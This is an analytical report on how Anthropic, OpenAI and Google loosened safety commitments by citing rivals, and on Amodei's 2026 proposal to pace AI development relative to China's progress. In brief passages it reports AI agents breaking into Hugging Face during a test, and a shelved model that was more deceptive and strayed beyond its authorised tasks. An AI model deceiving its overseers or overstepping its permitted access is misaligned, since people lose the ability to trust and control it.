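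A lead in AI can be useful even if the race has no end point. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding security flaws. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding concedes that this argument has some validity, because Chinese rules may require companies to report the flaws they find to the government. But Firefox's users benefited from the head start because Anthropic chose not to release the model to everyone.

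## What AI companies promised, and what they let a rival change

Several AI companies' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if others go ahead without them. Such a clause relies on a judgement about values if only a hostile dictatorship could trigger it, but not if another company in San Francisco could.

### Anthropic: from a rogue state to any competitor

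Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). A model at ASL-3, for example, would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself, and it would need much stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level whose required safeguards were not yet in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

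In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Elsewhere in the document, it said it could imagine loosening its rules in an emergency, if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

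That exception is almost purely moral-superiority framing, and it would have been very hard to use. An American competitor with a weak safety team would not have triggered it.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made an exception much easier to claim, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis. Under the wording in a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason is that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The rival no longer had to be bad, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Anthropic's summary of the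 most notable changes in version 2.0 lists eleven items but omits this one.

In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed a safeguard without mentioning rivals. It decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with regular access to the systems that run its models. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders misusing one. Eight days later it released the first model it protected at ASL-3.

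Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem: if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor quoted one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a second reason: Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

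One of Anthropic's thresholds covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Version 3.0 removed it, along with a commitment to make the case that such a model's risks were under control.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards but did not lower any it already had. For instance, security strong enough to stop theft by a well-resourced state went from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead. In return, it publishes a list of safety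 goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, applies its main competitor terms only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. But the delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safeguards, even if that requires a delay.

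Version 3.4 does not mention China, democracy or authoritarian governments. Any competitor counts as a rival, so even if the United States had the 12-to-24-month lead over China that Anthropic wants, the promise to delay would not apply if OpenAI or Google were close behind.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the rewrite as a matter of trust and points out that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for it, was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise nobody will honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the original promise was weaker than it appeared, which is much of the critics' complaint.

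### OpenAI: another developer without comparable safeguards

In its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in its preparedness work. OpenAI instead promised to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

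The 2025 version also added a competitor clause, which OpenAI announced as a response to shifts in the frontier landscape. It applies if another developer releases a High or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, on three conditions:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
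- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The rival can be any developer, in any country and with any values. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a weak limit, because if the rival has no safeguards, a company can meet the condition with minimal safeguards of its own.

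A less noticed passage may matter more. It lists what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews safeguards, should consider when deciding whether they are good enough. One item is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. A rival's carelessness can therefore count in an ordinary release decision, which requires no public acknowledgement. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

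OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. It strengthened its safeguards in 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the new monitoring used about 20% more computing power and that a new framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but the announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

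### Google: democracies should lead

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then pledged that the company would not build AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025).

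Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, it also deleted promises not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the new text, which replaces the ban with a procedure that calls for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

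In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They also wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights (Fortune, 2025).

Google's stated reason does not justify so broad a change. A belief that democracies should lead might justify an exception for the armed forces of democratic countries, but Google dropped its limits on both weapons and surveillance for every customer.

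Government demand explains more of Google's decision to delete its pledge than rivalry with China does. Since 2022, Google had been one of several companies sharing a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025, five months after the deletion, the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google would have wanted that business even if China had been a democracy. The appeal to democratic values may still have made the change easier to defend to employees, who had forced the company to make the pledge.

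### Which rival, and which motive

| Text | Who the rival is | How far safeguards can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Substantially, in an emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Any frontier AI developer | No stated limit |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Any frontier AI developer | To just above the rival's level |
| Google, 2025 | Unnamed competitors of the democracies | Pledge deleted |
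| Anthropic, 2026 | Any competitor | Not below its existing ASL-3 protections |

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk than older safety standards would allow. Google's blog post fits that description, but the OpenAI clause and the later Anthropic clauses don't, because they mention no country. The clauses became broader as the moral language disappeared, and the only version of Anthropic's clause that required a wicked rival was also the hardest to use.

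Commercial competition is the most obvious explanation for those clauses, but Anthropic also argued in 2026 that if responsible developers fall behind, they lose their ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections take over. This is a claim of moral superiority over other companies instead of other countries. Like the players in Tan's saviour's trap, Anthropic trusts itself more than its rivals, and it may be right to. But Anthropic makes its money by staying at the frontier, so its conduct alone can't show whether the moral or the commercial motive is stronger.

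### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within days of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic kept a different promise when the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions on how it used the company's Claude models. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage military systems.

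Both sides appealed to democracy. Amodei supported using AI to defend democracies but thought that in a few cases it could undermine democratic values. This is the "we must not" form of the moral argument. The government replied that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful technology.

The government had a serious point, because nobody elected Amodei. Khlaaf and West, who are critics of military AI, also object to technologists deciding what risks society should accept. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only measure risks, and public institutions should decide whether to accept them. But a company that declines to sell something does not take the decision away from elected officials. Congress could still pass a law on autonomous weapons or surveillance,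 and the department could still buy from someone else.

It did so within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic therefore kept its models out of work it objected to, but probably did much less to prevent that work.

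Anthropic lost a customer whose contract was worth up to $200 million. It also risked losing more business because other military suppliers might avoid a company with the label. But its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused, so the refusal also brought in some business.

This helps explain why Anthropic kept its limits on military use but relaxed its commitment to pause. Refusing a customer costs revenue but does not slow the next model. A pause would have let competitors catch up, and Anthropic said it could not accept that if it paused alone.

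### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

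The reported reasons concerned the model's behavior and did not depend on a claim about anyone's values. They also suited OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident after the Hugging Face break-in could have been very expensive. Still, rivals were selling powerful models at the time, and OpenAI did not treat that as a reason to release this one.

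The delay to customers was short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, but the wider effects were greater. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, adds that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has not said how much revenue any of this cost.

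OpenAI's decision to shelve one model is evidence that competition does not make all delay impossible, though it does not prove that OpenAI would do the same if the delay were a year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, went further, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

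### What makes a promise hard to reinterpret

A commitment is easier to enforce if outsiders can tell when it applies. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and the promise specifies no number of months. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model is more specific. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. But Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and admitted that it had proved hard to pin down.

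Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, settled any unintended ambiguity. Version 3.4 is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve if the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous. The trust can also demand an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission one only when a model is highly capable and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund say that, for now, the company will effectively be "grading its own homework".

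Nuclear engineers had a firmer standard. Starr proposed that the risk to the public from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in daily life. Outsiders can dispute that number or check a power station against it, but they can't do either with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". AI developers may not yet be able to estimate deaths this way, but they can at least publish test results and say in advance which result would stop a release.

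Publishing reasons for changes also helps. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with dated explanations, so readers can trace how the wording changed from a rogue state to any competitor. The explanations don't cover that change, though, so readers have to compare the versions to find it.

Finally, a policy can limit how far a company may weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic's commitment to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 applies whatever competitors do, but OpenAI's minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards weaken.

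### Rewriting a clause

OpenAI's competitor clause is a useful one to rewrite, because it already has a trigger and conditions. The trouble is that OpenAI alone decides what counts as "comparable", "rigorously" and "meaningfully". A version for biological weapons could read:

> This clause applies only if another developer has released a model to the public and two outside evaluators, named in Annex A, have published tests of it. Both evaluators must find that the model reaches our High threshold for biology and gives usable help with at least 50% of the dangerous requests in a fixed test. We may then relax only the safeguards listed in Annex B, and our own model must never help with more than 10% of the same requests. Thirty days before any change, we will publish the change, our reasons and each evaluator's opinion on whether it adds to the overall risk. If either says it does, we will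 not make the change. The change ends after six months unless we repeat every step.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the company's own model helps with 4% of the dangerous requests, and that the company would like to relax its filters because they also block legitimate biologists. The clause does not apply if a foreign laboratory is rumoured to be training something dangerous, because the laboratory has released nothing. It also does not apply if an American rival releases a model that helps with 35% of the requests. If any developer releases a model that helps with 80%, and both evaluators confirm it, the company may let its own figure rise to 10%.

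With the same test, OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would allow a figure of 79%. Its condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met. Under the rewritten clause, a journalist could check whether the company was entitled to act by reading the two evaluations and the company's notice.

The rewrite has drawbacks. If evaluators can't get proper access to a rival's model, the company has to keep its safeguards even if the rival is careless. Fixed tests also go out of date. Anthropic gave that as a reason for abandoning predefined tests in 2024, and it now calls specific lists of future controls "overly rigid". A company could let the evaluators update the test, as long as no update takes effect while the company is trying to use the clause.

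The clause also would not cover a secret programme in a hostile state, because nobody could publish tests of it. A company that wants an exception for that case should write it separately, as Anthropic did in 2023, and leave it to a government to declare the emergency.

A company could still delete the whole clause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety policies. That makes it harder to leave a change unexplained, as Anthropic did in 2024, but the law does not require a good justification.

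## Slowing AI only as far as the lead over China allows

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. On 12 September, its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers slow gains in AI capability together so that safety work can keep up, which he called pacing. But he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead China.

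In January, Amodei still thought any slowdown was impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. His opinion of autocracies had not improved by September, but he had become more worried about the technology. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

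*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) starts with Jacob Coxon accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay.

### Three steps and a condition

Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and protect each one. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

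His first step is for every frontier company to let outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, work inside it with employee-like access. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

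Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Amodei said they would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard those agreements would be to verify. The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order.

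*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay in an education newsletter, summarises the condition about China. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that this would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He thought the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

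Moral-superiority framing therefore supports restraint only while democracies are ahead of China. The weakest part of the argument is the claim about American care, because an incident involving an American company's agents prompted the essay. Amodei also acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other two reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, would hold even if China had no AI industry. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came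 to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He made no exception for China, though Anthropic alone would decide when that promise applied.

### The lead as a budget

Amodei's condition treats the lead as a budget of time that democracies can spend on safety. The following arithmetic is this report's own.

Measure capability in months of progress at the leader's full speed. The leader starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of full speed, while the rival moves at full speed. The rival gains 1 − f months of progress every month, so it draws level after L/(1 − f) months. At full speed, the leader would have reached the same point L months sooner. With a lead of 8 months, chosen only for illustration:

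| Leader's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months the same progress takes at full speed | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a full pause) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but it does not increase the total delay. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. An 8-month lead is too short for that. This helps explain why he wants tighter export controls as well as a slowdown, since a longer lead allows a longer delay. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in its paper on 2028 would allow about the delay he had in mind.

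Democracies would also have to choose when to use their lead to slow down. In a model by Gan, three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month period of rapid progress. If that is roughly right, slowing down early would use up months of lead that would reduce the danger more later. But a country that saves its lead may lose it to theft or copying before it can use it.

### If the rival's speed also changes

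The table assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. Now let the rival move at a speed v, where 1 is the leader's full speed. It draws level after L/(v − f) months, and the delay gained is (1 − f) × L/(v − f). Suppose again that the lead is 8 months and the leader slows to half speed:

- If the rival slows to 0.75, it needs 32 months to draw level, and the leader gains 16 months of delay.
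- If the rival speeds up to 1.25, it draws level in under 11 months, and the leader gains only about 5.
- If the rival also slows to 0.5, it never draws level, and the delay can go on for as long as both sides keep to that speed.

Slower American progress might slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Anthropic says they keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models. Some of them may also be racing only because everyone else is. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wrote that holding back would be pointless because other companies would develop the same models anyway. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." But he also distrusts Anthropic and does not want it to control the most advanced AI, so he might not ease off if it slowed down while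 staying ahead. He is only one researcher and does not set China's pace.

If China saw a chance to take the lead, it might instead speed up, for example by pooling computing power now spread across several companies. Tighter chip controls would make that harder. Amodei's proposal depends heavily on which of these effects is larger, and nobody has measured them.

### How far ahead the United States is

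Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US leads China by only a few months in AI research and development but has about nine times as much computing power. He argues that this computing advantage gives the US room to slow AI development.

According to Parrack, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so the American lab's research might be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese lab's v would then be about 0.53, and the American lab could slow to three quarters of its full speed without losing any of its lead. The United States could also run far more AI. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China for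 everything else.

If American research is nearly twice as fast, copying is a likely reason the lead is still only a few months. Parrack warns that the lead means little if China can steal American models or research secrets, and he thinks a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. He also doubts that racing is always faster, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

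Gan assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research computing to double its speed, so halving its speed would mean giving up three quarters of that computing. In Gan's model, giving up only half the computing stretches the 18 months to about 22.

### What followed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon backed the idea of pacing, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that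 it sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists the companies' own internal controls.

The accord supports something close to Amodei's first step, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests he saw less need for a second step.

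That month, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. Before the two countries' talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had suggested that they agree on a definition of urgent safety concerns, which would help them decide when to use such a line. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither country can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI.

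On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

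Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity much. Such a limit might therefore change how labs improve their models without slowing them down.

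Britain wants to begin with a wider group of countries than Amodei does. In a statement headed *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The listed subjects do not include a limit on how fast AI is developed. China and Russia belong to the G20, so Britain would be negotiating with authoritarian governments from the start.

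### When pacing can last

Fudenberg and Koh study whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to full, and safety research advances at a fixed speed below full. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

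If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, that safety research advances half as fast as AI does in a race, and that the risk is constant once AI passes the safe level. Profits would then grow by 10% a year if both firms stayed at the safe level, so they do better pacing together once the yearly risk of disaster is above about 10%. The firms in this model ignore the harm that a disaster does to everyone else. If they cared about it, they would slow down at a lower risk.

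In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader may go some distance past the safe level, but it then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level, they hold back together, unless they have already gone too far past the safe level. So a follower that races to catch up has not necessarily rejected restraint. Shared restraint in this model begins at parity, the point at which the democracies' restraint would end under Amodei's condition. The difference arises because Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose some profit when a rival draws level, while Amodei fears military domination. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though their model leaves out that fear.

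Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more tempting. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem among American companies if the evaluators can share their findings with the other companies. The problem would remain between the United States and China unless Chinese labs accepted evaluators too.

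Gan applies a similar model to the White House accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three follow the limit on research that would be best for them jointly, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Audits could make labs work harder on safety, but making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk only to 53.6%.

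The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Still, the common limit adds 51 months, more than six times the 8-month lead in the example. If Gan's figures are even roughly right, American labs could not slow down as much as would be best for them jointly without using up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down. Gan also finds that labs would slow down on their own if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. But China could read those discoveries too, so publishing them would give up the lead that Amodei wants to use.

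### Objections to the condition

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the United States is supposed to be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or stronger cyber defences. He thinks only a gap that changes what one side can do to the other should count. Without a definition, anyone who wants to end a slowdown can claim that China is closer than it is, much as Americans exaggerated Soviet missile strength. Governments could choose a measure in advance, such as computing power or the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side cannot stop. But the dispute over perplexity shows that even two companies that want to slow down do not yet agree on a measure.

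Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate dangers. He argues that domination could happen even if China kept control of its AI.

Amodei also has a financial interest in what he proposes. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The state-run People's Daily Online made the same charge in a report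 headlined *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

The charge is fair, but a proposal that serves a company can still be right. Anthropic is making a real concession by letting outsiders watch how it trains its models, even if Puel considers its commitments modest. Other critics think the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against slowing down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

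A longer lead might also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei, because a lead long enough to allow a year or two of extra safety work might also provoke an attack. A hotline would help with accidents, but not with a deliberate decision to act preemptively.

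China would have less reason to act if it had a deal it could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China with throttling, presumably of its AI development, to encourage a mutual deal on pacing. But such a threat could add to the fear of a closing window. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise treats Chinese restraint as something the United States must secure if it slows down.

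Such an agreement would not require either side to think well of the other. The governments that signed the 1963 test ban distrusted each other, but the ban worked because each could detect the other's tests from abroad. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* treats coordination among democracies as only a beginning and calls for AI verification that could work "during periods of rivalry and low trust". AI training is harder to observe from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and inspectors inside a lab might learn its secrets. Amodei objects to a pause on moral grounds, but *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

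If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would stay the same and would no longer limit how long the slowdown could last. But China would also stay behind, and Salib thinks it would refuse to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the alternative is for the leader to let the follower catch up, and then for both to hold back. The United States would have to accept parity with a government it considers worse, in return for being able to check what that government is doing.
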